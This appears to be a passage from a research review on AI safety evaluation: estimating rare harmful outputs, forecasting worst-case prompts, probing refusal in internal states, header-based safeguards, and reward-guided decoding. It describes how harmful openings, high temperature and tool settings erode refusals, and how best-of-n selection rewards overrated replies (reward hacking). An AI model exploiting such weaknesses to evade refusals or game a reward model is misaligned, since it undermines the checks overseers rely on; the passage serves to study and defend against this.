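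In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models and prompts. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which hid this problem. That adjustment couldn't be made in practice, because the true probabilities would be unknown. QLD's estimates weren't zero, but they were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

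Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their estimated probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event could be nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. Under an error measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. Under a measure that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer.

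All of these results concern single tokens, random strings of text and models with at most four layers. They don't show how accurate the methods would be for a complete harmful reply from a large model.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a larger set. They estimate q for each prompt in the small test and convert it into a score:

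ψ = −ln(−ln q)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the highest q is about 10⁻⁸ in a set of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ in a set of 1,000. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase, and on a straight line it halves again with each further one, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

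They tested this on Claude models with prompts asking about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

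Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest q would exceed 0.5.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when every prompt gets one sample:

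P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − Π_i (1 − q_i)

The probability of getting at least one harmful response can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 prompts has a probability q of 0.0003 of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one is about 95%.

Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts with their importance-sampling estimates instead of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and a random split probably put versions of the same request in both. Neither group tested whether the forecasts hold when users change the kinds of prompts they send, as people trying to get round safeguards are likely to do.

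### When greedy tests are useful

Greedy tests are useful when a result needs to be repeatable, such as when a developer checks whether a software change has altered the model's replies, or an investigator tries to reproduce a past failure. Joshi and colleagues accept both uses, though they argue against greedy decoding as a general standard. Rounding can still change some greedy replies, but they vary much less than sampled ones.

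If a company uses greedy decoding and doesn't let users change it, a greedy test measures the system people use. Asking the same question again will usually get the same refusal, so most of the unlikely answers that greedy decoding hides never reach anyone. The remaining risk comes mainly from prompts that the test didn't include, which is the case Wu and Hilton studied. A service that samples at T = 1 uses a different decoder from the one a greedy test measures.

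Whether a tiny q matters depends on how many requests the model answers and how much damage one bad reply could do. If q, the chance that a reply is harmful, is one in a million, someone who asks 100 times has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful reply. A service that receives a million such requests a day will produce one harmful reply a day on average, and has a 63% chance of producing at least one on a given day. That rate may be tolerable if the harmful reply is an insulting joke, but not if it gives working instructions for a weapon.

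## Is the decision to refuse made before the first word?

For the representation test, researchers examine a model's internal state after it has read the prompt but before it has written anything, whereas counting refusals requires finished replies.

### How to read an internal state

Qwen2.5-7B passes every token through 28 layers, or blocks. Each token has its own vector, and each block adds something to it:

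vector after block l = vector after block l − 1 + output of block l

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. A block can also use the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole request. After the final block and some rescaling, this vector is the h that the model uses to compute the probabilities for the first token of its reply.

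A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from one of these vectors:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. They often judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two answered prompts score 0.7 and 0.2, the refused prompt scores higher in three of the four refused-answered pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

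The *logit lens* applies the network's last step to the vector from an intermediate block to show which token would rank first if the model skipped its remaining blocks. It requires no fitting.

### A refusal that shows in advance

Howard and colleagues fitted probes to the last prompt token in seven open models for a faster version of their refusal gate. They trained each probe on the model's greedy replies to 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. On another 500 prompts, the probes predicted greedy refusals with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used those 500 prompts to choose the block for each probe.

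The probes detect more than whether a prompt came from the harmful half of the data. Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour matched the harmful and harmless labels on only about 84% of similar prompts, so a probe that detected only the label could not score close to 0.996. The probes might still be measuring the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, with the model refusing when that estimate passes some threshold.

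High accuracy at the last prompt token is not very surprising because, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out, that token's vector is one linear step away from the logits of the first reply token. Qwen2.5 began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I", so a vector that determines the first token should also contain a good deal of information about the refusal.

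Howard and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 17 refusals to find the block at which "sorry", the third token of these replies, becomes Qwen2.5's top prediction. "Sorry" ranked first in none of them at block 18, in 14 at block 22 and in all 17 by block 23. The researchers conclude that the refusal precedes its wording, but add that the logit lens doesn't locate a causal decision point. The probe for Qwen2.5 could detect the refusal before the reply started, but it also worked best at block 22, so this comparison doesn't show that the refusal forms in an earlier block than "sorry" does.

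Another probe in the same paper sorted harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence and illegal drugs, with an average AUROC of 0.937 at block 22. It already scored 0.903 at the first block. One block of computation probably can't do much more than pick up telling words, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model has reached a considered judgement.

### How sampling loses a refusal

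Temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them, so the state at the last prompt token is the same at T = 0 and T = 2. If one sample refuses a prompt and another complies with it, a probe on that state gives both the same score.

In the example with three openings, "I cannot" has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 2. Suppose that after any other opening the model still refuses with probability r. The total probability of a refusal at T = 2 is then 0.69 + 0.31r, which is about 0.71 if r is 0.05 and 0.97 if r is 0.9. The internal state before the first token can favour refusal equally strongly in both cases. Once the decoder draws "Sure", the model computes a new state from text that includes it, and refuses from there with probability r. Training with harmful starts, as Qi and colleagues did, raises r.

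The probes are a poor guide to this risk, because they learned from greedy replies, which hide it.

Howard and colleagues tracked how Qwen2.5's responses continued after the first sampled token, using the 91 harmful prompts to which its greedy response was a standard refusal. At temperature 2, 57% of the samples began with the same four tokens as the greedy response, 19% began with a listed refusal opening that was worded differently, and 24% matched no listed refusal opening. Most of that 24% probably still refused in some form, since about 93% of the model's samples on refused prompts from that test set were refusals.

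They also measured *features*, which are directions in the residual stream that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to identify. The autoencoder expresses each vector as a sum of 64 features from a dictionary of 131,072. One feature at block 27 tends to be active when the model refuses. Over the first four tokens of the reply, it was active at 48.7% of positions at T = 1 and 41.4% at T = 2, while comparison features barely changed.

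The feature was active at 56.1% of positions in samples that repeated the greedy opening, and at 26.3% in samples that opened with a different refusal. A language model that examined the feature's activity described it as marking safety framing or refusal-style wording. If that is right, the feature would be less active whenever the wording changed, even in a reply that refused just as firmly. The measurements show that refusal features weaken after an unusual opening, but they can't show that this weakening makes the model comply.

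### Judging harm and choosing to refuse

A probe can find information that predicts refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. To test this, researchers change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the residual stream causally controlled refusal in the chat models they studied.

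That direction might represent harm, or only the act of refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, in which the instruction is followed by markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted had vectors similar to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but similar to those of other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

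The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the internal state changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

However, models also use the word "No" to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words, and that it would be worth finding out whether models have a more general concept of declining.

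The experiment has also had mixed results on other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a harm direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same size.

How separate the two directions look depends on where researchers measure them. Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the similarity peaks around block 12 and falls in the late blocks. But it computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts at two different positions, so part of the difference between them may come from position alone. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal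 Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured both at the last prompt token and found them closely aligned, at 76% to 97% of the highest similarity that noise in the data allowed.

Rodríguez and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, because it doesn't rely on the angle between two directions. They gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through software tools. With tools, refusals fell from 94.1% to 9.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.5% to 78.0% for Gemma-4-12B. A harm direction learned from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. At the same harm score, models refused less often when they had tools, even though their weights were unchanged.

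*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a similar split in a medical model, using a method that turns the model's internal states into written "thoughts". Safety concerns appeared in these thoughts while the model was reading 11 of 14 requests that it refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. An explicit intention to refuse mostly appeared only once the model began to write. When the model complied with an unsafe request, the same concerns appeared but the intention never did. The samples are small, and an intention might exist before this method detects it, as Howard and colleagues' probes suggest.

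### When the reply starts with reasoning

In reasoning models, the internal state at the first reasoning token predicts refusal much better than the token itself. For Phi-4-Reasoning, Ri and colleagues' predictions scored 0.90 using the state and 0.52 using the token. Internal states seem to predict other choices too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model had produced any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Steering the internal state reversed between 7% and 79% of these choices, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

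A model that leans towards refusal early in its reasoning may no longer do so by the time it answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to score how inclined several models were to refuse throughout their reasoning. The score dropped sharply just before the answer in poorly aligned models, but little or not at all in well-aligned ones. Reblitz-Richardson made GPT-OSS-20B refuse seven out of seven harmless requests by starting its reasoning with an argument for refusing, so its decision wasn't fixed in advance either.

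The strongest causal evidence that refusal can build up as a model writes comes from Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) added a harm direction to its residual stream at layer 10. When they did this in a single pass, refusal tokens became more likely at that layer, but the effect vanished before the output. When they added the direction at every token the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had accepted before, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. They tested only this model, and the result might not hold for models that answer at once.

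### Harm that stays readable deep in a reply

Once an aligned model has started a harmful answer, its later tokens are close to what the base model would write. The model may no longer detect the harm, or it may still detect it and continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found evidence for the second explanation in models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

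One study inserted new *assistant headers*, the markers that tell a model to begin its turn, at intervals during a reply and probed the model's state at each one. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, consistently better than probes on the last token of the reply itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt and separated as the reply went on. Howard and colleagues' near-perfect probes, by contrast, used plainly worded prompts, whose harm is easier to detect at the start. Chua and colleagues also found that models can detect harmful content as they write it, even after missing the harm in the prompt.

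Zhang and colleagues built two safeguards on this. In the first, the software makes a copy of the unfinished reply, adds a header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original continues. The second safeguard applies a probe to the header instead of generating more tokens, and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

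They tested both on replies that already contained long harmful passages. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the software stopped it, after 500 harmful tokens. Each range covers the results from four sets of requests.

| Safeguard | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| New header, model continues | 79.2–93.6% |
| New header, probe | 99.7–100% |

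The probe stayed close to 100% in all the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, whose internal states outsiders can't read, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With new headers, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500.

Frequent checks could easily stop harmless replies as well. A 500-token reply checked every 25 tokens is checked 20 times. If each check independently had a 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless reply, the checks would stop almost 10% of such replies. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, they wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of replies on seven standard benchmarks, and 0.4% on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The 0.4% presumably excludes the model's own refusals, since the model refused 14.0% of those questions with no safeguard.

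The first safeguard works without changing the weights, so the trained model must already be disposed to refuse partway through a harmful reply, given the right cue. Safety training mostly teaches models what to do at the start of a turn, and a new header starts another turn with the harmful text already in the context. The alignment is still shallow in ordinary use, because no header appears in the middle of a normal reply. The KL divergence along such a reply doesn't measure how the model would respond to a new header.

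The probe results are weaker evidence about alignment, although Zhang and colleagues take them as a sign of "innate" safety. A model may learn to recognise harm from ordinary text, before any safety training. Reblitz-Richardson could read moral content from OLMo-3's internal state at every training stage tested. However, the direction that controls refusal was largely new after alignment training, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model. Zhang and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. In a DeepSeek model, new headers alone were much less effective, yet the probe still detected nearly all the harm. The probe also worked on models that had been further trained to comply with harmful requests.

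Training can strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned two models so that the harm and refusal directions became active together on harmful requests, during the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Jailbreak attempts then succeeded less than a quarter as often, and needless refusals did not increase.

Zhang and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and use the surrounding software to link detecting harm to refusing. When the model continues from a new header, its own weights determine what it treats as harmful and when it refuses. The probe detects harm using a small set of additional weights, fitted to about 30,000 labelled conversations, and the software issues the refusal.

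## Can best-of-n and reward-guided decoding replace alignment training?

Zhang and colleagues' probe can stop a harmful reply but can't produce a better one, which a reward model can help to find. If choosing replies by reward worked as well as using the rewards to train the weights, developers could leave the language model unchanged and align it during decoding, though each request would need more computing.

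### The same target for training and decoding

As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, reward models usually rest on the assumption that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

If reply A scores 2 points higher than reply B, people prefer A about 88% of the time. Adding 10 points to every reply's score would not change this percentage, so a score means little except in comparison with other scores.

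For a prompt x and reply probabilities π, the RLHF objective can be rearranged:

E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

Here π* is the earlier solution, π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ), divided by Z(x) so that its probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) points out that Z(x) is intractable because it is a sum over every possible reply, so training and decoding both have to approximate π*.

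*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a direct way to approximate π*. The decoder draws n replies from π_ref and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). The distribution of the chosen reply approaches π* as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of π* from this distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With β = 0.5 and n = 16, that is less than 0.09. With β = 0.1, which favours high rewards much more strongly, keeping the same bound takes about 64,000 samples.

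### How far can best-of-n move a model?

To see how far ordinary best-of-n moves the probabilities, imagine laying every possible reply along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest reward to the highest, with each reply taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling a reply is then the same as picking a random point u. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the highest, which has density n·u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from a single random point is:

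∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 nats at n = 16 (nats are the units of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. The calculation counts every point on the line as a separate outcome, but all the points within one reply's stretch produce the same text, and merging outcomes cannot raise a KL divergence. If a model has only two possible replies, each with probability 0.5, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

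The base model in the earlier example gave "I cannot", "Sure" and "Well" probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If the reward model ranks the refusal first and "Well" second, best-of-4 changes these to 0.34, 0.13 and 0.53. The divergence is 0.52, below the bound of 0.64. The bound is nearly exact when n samples are unlikely to include the same reply twice, which is normal for long replies, but it is much too high for a question like "What is the capital of France?".

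For a given number of samples, the formula limits how far best-of-n can move from the base model, a limit that training doesn't have. The number of samples therefore has to grow exponentially with the distance. In the earlier example of a long reply, the opening and 300 later positions together put the aligned model about 3.6 nats from its base, so best-of-n would need at least 95 samples to move as far. A distance of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats more than a billion.

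Best-of-n achieves a high win rate for how far it moves outputs from the base model's distribution. Beirami and colleagues show that its reply scores higher under the reward model than a single ordinary sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, since the extra sample has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1. This limit is 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16.

Amini and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Joy Qiping Yang and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n becomes equivalent to π* as replies grow longer. The proof also assumes access to the true reward, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). The equivalence can fail for short replies. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible replies in which best-of-n balances reward and divergence worse than π* does until n reaches about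 50. In another three-reply example, from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n and π* give the replies quite different probabilities but achieve almost the same win rate at the same divergence.

### Good replies have to be there to find

Suppose the scorer is perfect and a share p of the model's replies to a prompt are acceptable. By the earlier formula for repeated sampling, best-of-n returns an acceptable reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 30%, four samples include an acceptable reply 76% of the time. If p is 0.01%, 16 samples include one only 0.16% of the time, and an even chance takes about 6,900 samples. The starting model therefore has to give acceptable replies enough probability for a sampler to find them, which researchers call the problem of coverage.

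A model's average rate of acceptable answers doesn't show its coverage, meaning the share of prompts it can answer acceptably at all. If a model always answers 30 of 100 prompts acceptably and never the other 70, its average is 30%, and best-of-n will stay at 30% however large n is.

Reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem, because it also learns from the model's own samples. But its updates accumulate, so a reply that was rare at first can become common, whereas best-of-n starts again from π_ref with every request. Supervised fine-tuning can also train the model on replies it would almost never have written.

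### Scoring replies that aren't finished

Instead of waiting for complete replies, a decoder can use rewards to choose each token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule:

score(token) = ln π_ref(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far plus token)

The softmax turns these scores into new probabilities, with w playing the part of 1/β. In the earlier RLHF example this rule would give exactly the right result, but only because the reward of each opening was already known. In general, the right adjustment depends on all the replies that a token could lead to:

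π*(token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · E[ exp( r(whole reply)/β ) ]

Here E is an average over the ways π_ref might finish the reply. Suppose a safe reply gets a reward of 1, a harmful one gets 0, and "Well" leads to each half the time. With β = 0.5, the correct factor for "Well" is (e² + 1)/2, or about 4.2. This factor can't be determined from the word alone, and computing it exactly would mean considering every possible ending.

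Chittepu and colleagues compared three methods that deal with this differently:

- ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) applies a reward model trained on whole replies to unfinished ones, which it never saw in training.
- PARGS trains a reward model on unfinished replies, but gives each opening the label of the full reply it came from. If a good reply and a bad one both start with "That sounds difficult", the same words get opposite labels.
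- CD-Q, a form of controlled decoding, trains a separate scorer to predict the reward that the finished reply will earn.

CD-Q did best of the three, which fits the theory because its scorer estimates something close to what the formula requires. But by the researchers' main measure, all three methods were less helpful and less harmful than the model they started from.

### Choosing a block at a time

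A compromise is to generate a few candidates for the next block of text, keep the one with the highest score, and continue from there. Generating three candidates for each of four blocks takes about as much compute as generating three full replies, but the final text is one of 81 possible combinations. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

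In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tested AdaSearch, a method that samples many candidates for the first block of a reply and fewer for later ones, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block. They compared it with best-of-30 on eight models, using the same computing budget for both methods. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method's reply beat the model's own unguided reply. On a set of harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B's replies won 89.4% of the time with AdaSearch and 75.4% with best-of-30. All eight models did better with AdaSearch on both safety datasets, and seven did better on mathematics.

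This agrees with the evidence that a reply's opening largely determines whether it is safe. On 50 prompts, the variance of the reward scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. But scores of unfinished replies predicted the final score least well at the start, so AdaSearch draws the most samples where its scorer is least reliable. The pattern also has exceptions, such as DeepSeek-7B on harmful questions, where the average reward was 0.23 with most samples at the start, 0.22 with most at the end and 0.20 with an even spread.

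AdaSearch also won 84% to 93% of comparisons on writing positive film reviews, compared with 52% to 63% for supervised fine-tuning, and it beat DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness for both models tested. The film-review test gave AdaSearch an advantage, because its decoder had a reward model for sentiment while supervised fine-tuning had only examples. A high win rate over a model's own unguided replies shows only that the replies improved, and they could still often be harmful.

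### Adding a price for harm

A single score has to combine helpfulness with safety, and developers often choose the balance by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues use two models, one that scores helpfulness (r) and one that scores harm (c), and combine them:

r_λ(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

Suppose a decoder scores each reply as its helpfulness minus λ times its harm score. One reply has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm score of 4, and another has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm score of −1. The decoder picks the harmful reply when λ = 0 and switches to the safe one once λ exceeds 0.4.

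Their method, LARA, sets λ from a limit on average harm. It samples replies to a small set of prompts and uses them to estimate the average harm under π* for a given λ. This average never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a particular reply can still exceed it. The link to π* is exact only for methods that score whole replies, so for token-by-token guidance the chosen λ is a reasonable guess.

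They tested this on two 3-billion-parameter models that had already had supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. With Llama, best-of-n produced very harmful replies when it selected for helpfulness alone. With λ = 0.6, the value from LARA, best-of-n was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method that also takes harm into account, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the weights using a helpfulness model and a harm model, still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison is fairer than the one with supervised fine-tuning because the decoder and the training both had access to helpfulness and harm scores.

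The choice of judge affects how well LARA appears to work. When GPT-4o-mini rated the replies, changing λ made little difference to the ratings for best-of-n. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two specialised scoring models, so both ratings may have measured overall quality.

### What the extra computing costs

Best-of-n can draw its samples in parallel to limit the delay, but it still divides the number of replies a server can produce by n. Although training takes a lot of compute, it is done once, whereas best-of-n needs extra compute for every reply.

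Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tried to draw fewer samples. Their method, GGRO, measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities as the language model writes. Where entropy is high, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to find a token that should raise the score and inserts it. The language model then continues to the next high-entropy point. After a few attempts at that segment, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward.

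The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness, XSTest measures needless refusals, and MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions. The last two columns give the total time for 100 prompts.

| Method | Helpfulness | Needless refusals | MMLU-Pro correct | Minutes, short replies | Minutes, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 8.03 | 6.0% | 44.1% | not given | not given |
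| ARGS | 8.12 | 4.0% | 51.4% | 212 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 0.4% | 52.5% | 201 | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 8.75 | 3.6% | 54.0% | 252 | 367 |

Best-of-64 took almost 13 minutes per exam question. GGRO took under four, partly because it intervened less often in long replies, but even that is far too slow for most services. In a safety test designed to weaken refusals, best-of-64 cut the rate of harmful replies from 54.0% to 34.3%, and GGRO cut it to 26.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 only lowered the rate from 67.8% to 65.9%.

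Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had alignment training, so these gains are in addition to those from training. AdaSearch also improved a model already trained with DPO. The results are good evidence for combining alignment training with these decoding methods, but weaker evidence for replacing it with them.

### When the reward model is wrong

Reward models make mistakes, and because best-of-n picks the reply with the highest score, it tends to pick replies whose scores are too high. Performance can therefore get worse as n grows, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

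Suppose 30% of a model's replies are acceptable, and the reward model correctly scores them 1. Another 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model mistakenly scores them 2. It correctly scores the rest 0. On ordinary samples the reward model looks very accurate, with a mean squared error of only 0.004.

| n | Acceptable reply returned | Overrated reply returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.4% |
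| 16 | 98% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |

The first few samples mostly add acceptable replies. After about 16 samples, nearly every batch contains one, and further samples mainly raise the chance of drawing the overrated reply.

Lin and Zhang saw the same thing on MMLU-Pro. As they raised n from 2 to 48, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of the chosen answers kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as they increased its attempts per segment from one to eight, though this is a much smaller search.

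Stopping at n = 16 would solve the problem in the invented example, but the best n differs between prompts and nobody knows it in advance. Soft best-of-n doesn't always pick the top-scoring reply, so it gives an overrated reply less of an advantage. Aminian and colleagues find that this helps most when the reward model is poor. In the example, with very many samples, soft best-of-n returns an acceptable reply at most 85% of the time, at β ≈ 0.3. That is much better than ordinary best-of-n at n = 1,000 (37%), but worse than ordinary best-of-n at n = 16 (98%).

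The weakness of soft best-of-n is that its weights grow exponentially with the reward. At β ≈ 0.3, a reply that scores 2 gets about 26 times the weight of a reply that scores 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose weights that grow only in a straight line:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max( 0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β )

Here λ is a cut-off, not the penalty on harm, and the algorithm sets it so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the best solution when the penalty for leaving π_ref uses the χ² divergence (which squares the probability ratios) instead of the KL divergence. To sample from it, the algorithm estimates λ from one batch of replies, then draws more replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With β = 0.15 in the example, the cut-off is about 0.5. The overrated reply gets three times the weight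 of an acceptable one, and the method returns an acceptable reply 99% of the time, even as it draws more samples.

### How much regret is unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues also work out how well any such method could do. They measure *regret*, the gap in true reward between a good comparison policy q and the method's own replies. Two quantities set the limits. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's replies. The other is coverage:

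C = E_q[ q(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

If q spreads its probability over the acceptable replies in proportion to π_ref, C is 1/p, where p is the probability that a reply from π_ref is acceptable. C is about 3.3 when p is 30% and 10,000 when p is 0.01%, so a high C means poor coverage.

For any alignment method, there are cases where regret is at least ¼√(C·ε²). This assumes C is at least 16, but no amount of computing removes the limit. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that regret is at most:

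C/n + √(n·ε²)

As n grows, the first term falls because the samples start to include good replies, and the second rises because they start to include overrated ones. Even with the best choice of n, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n does no better than this. If ε were 1,000 times smaller, the best possible bound would shrink 1,000-fold, but the bound for best-of-n would shrink only 100-fold.

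The paper's own method, inference-time pessimism, reaches the limit up to a constant factor. It needs somewhat more samples, roughly 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), and requires choosing β. Its guarantee does not weaken as n grows, although its performance can fall to the guaranteed level if it starts out better. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then declined, while the new method's accuracy did not decline.

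Best-of-n is close to optimal when n is well chosen and q makes no reply much more probable than π_ref does. Best-of-16 does so well in the invented example because q makes no acceptable reply more than 3.3 times as probable as π_ref does.

These errors can affect training too. RLHF includes a KL penalty partly because a model can otherwise learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain. Training can build these errors into the weights, whereas a developer using best-of-n can replace the reward model without retraining the language model.

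### Moving best-of-n into the weights

If best-of-n works well but costs too much, a developer can train a model to imitate its results. Amini and colleagues do this with *variational best-of-n*, which minimises the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. They show that the objective is at least as large as a simpler expression:

(n − 1) · E[ ln F(r(y)) ] − KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

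F is the probability that a random reply from the starting model scores lower than y, and π_θ is the model in training. This objective is much like the RLHF objective, with n playing the role of β, but it uses a reply's rank instead of its reward. At n = 16, the first term is −1.6 for a reply that beats 90% of others and −10.4 for one that beats half of them. Doubling every reward would not change either number, so the training is less sensitive to a badly scaled reward model. The model in training can still learn to prefer replies that the reward model ranks too high.

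Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared how well different methods balanced reward and divergence. Variational best-of-n produced half of the fine-tuned models with the best balance, more than DPO or standard reinforcement learning. Best-of-n itself was still better, but fine-tuning on the replies it had selected did not give a good balance.

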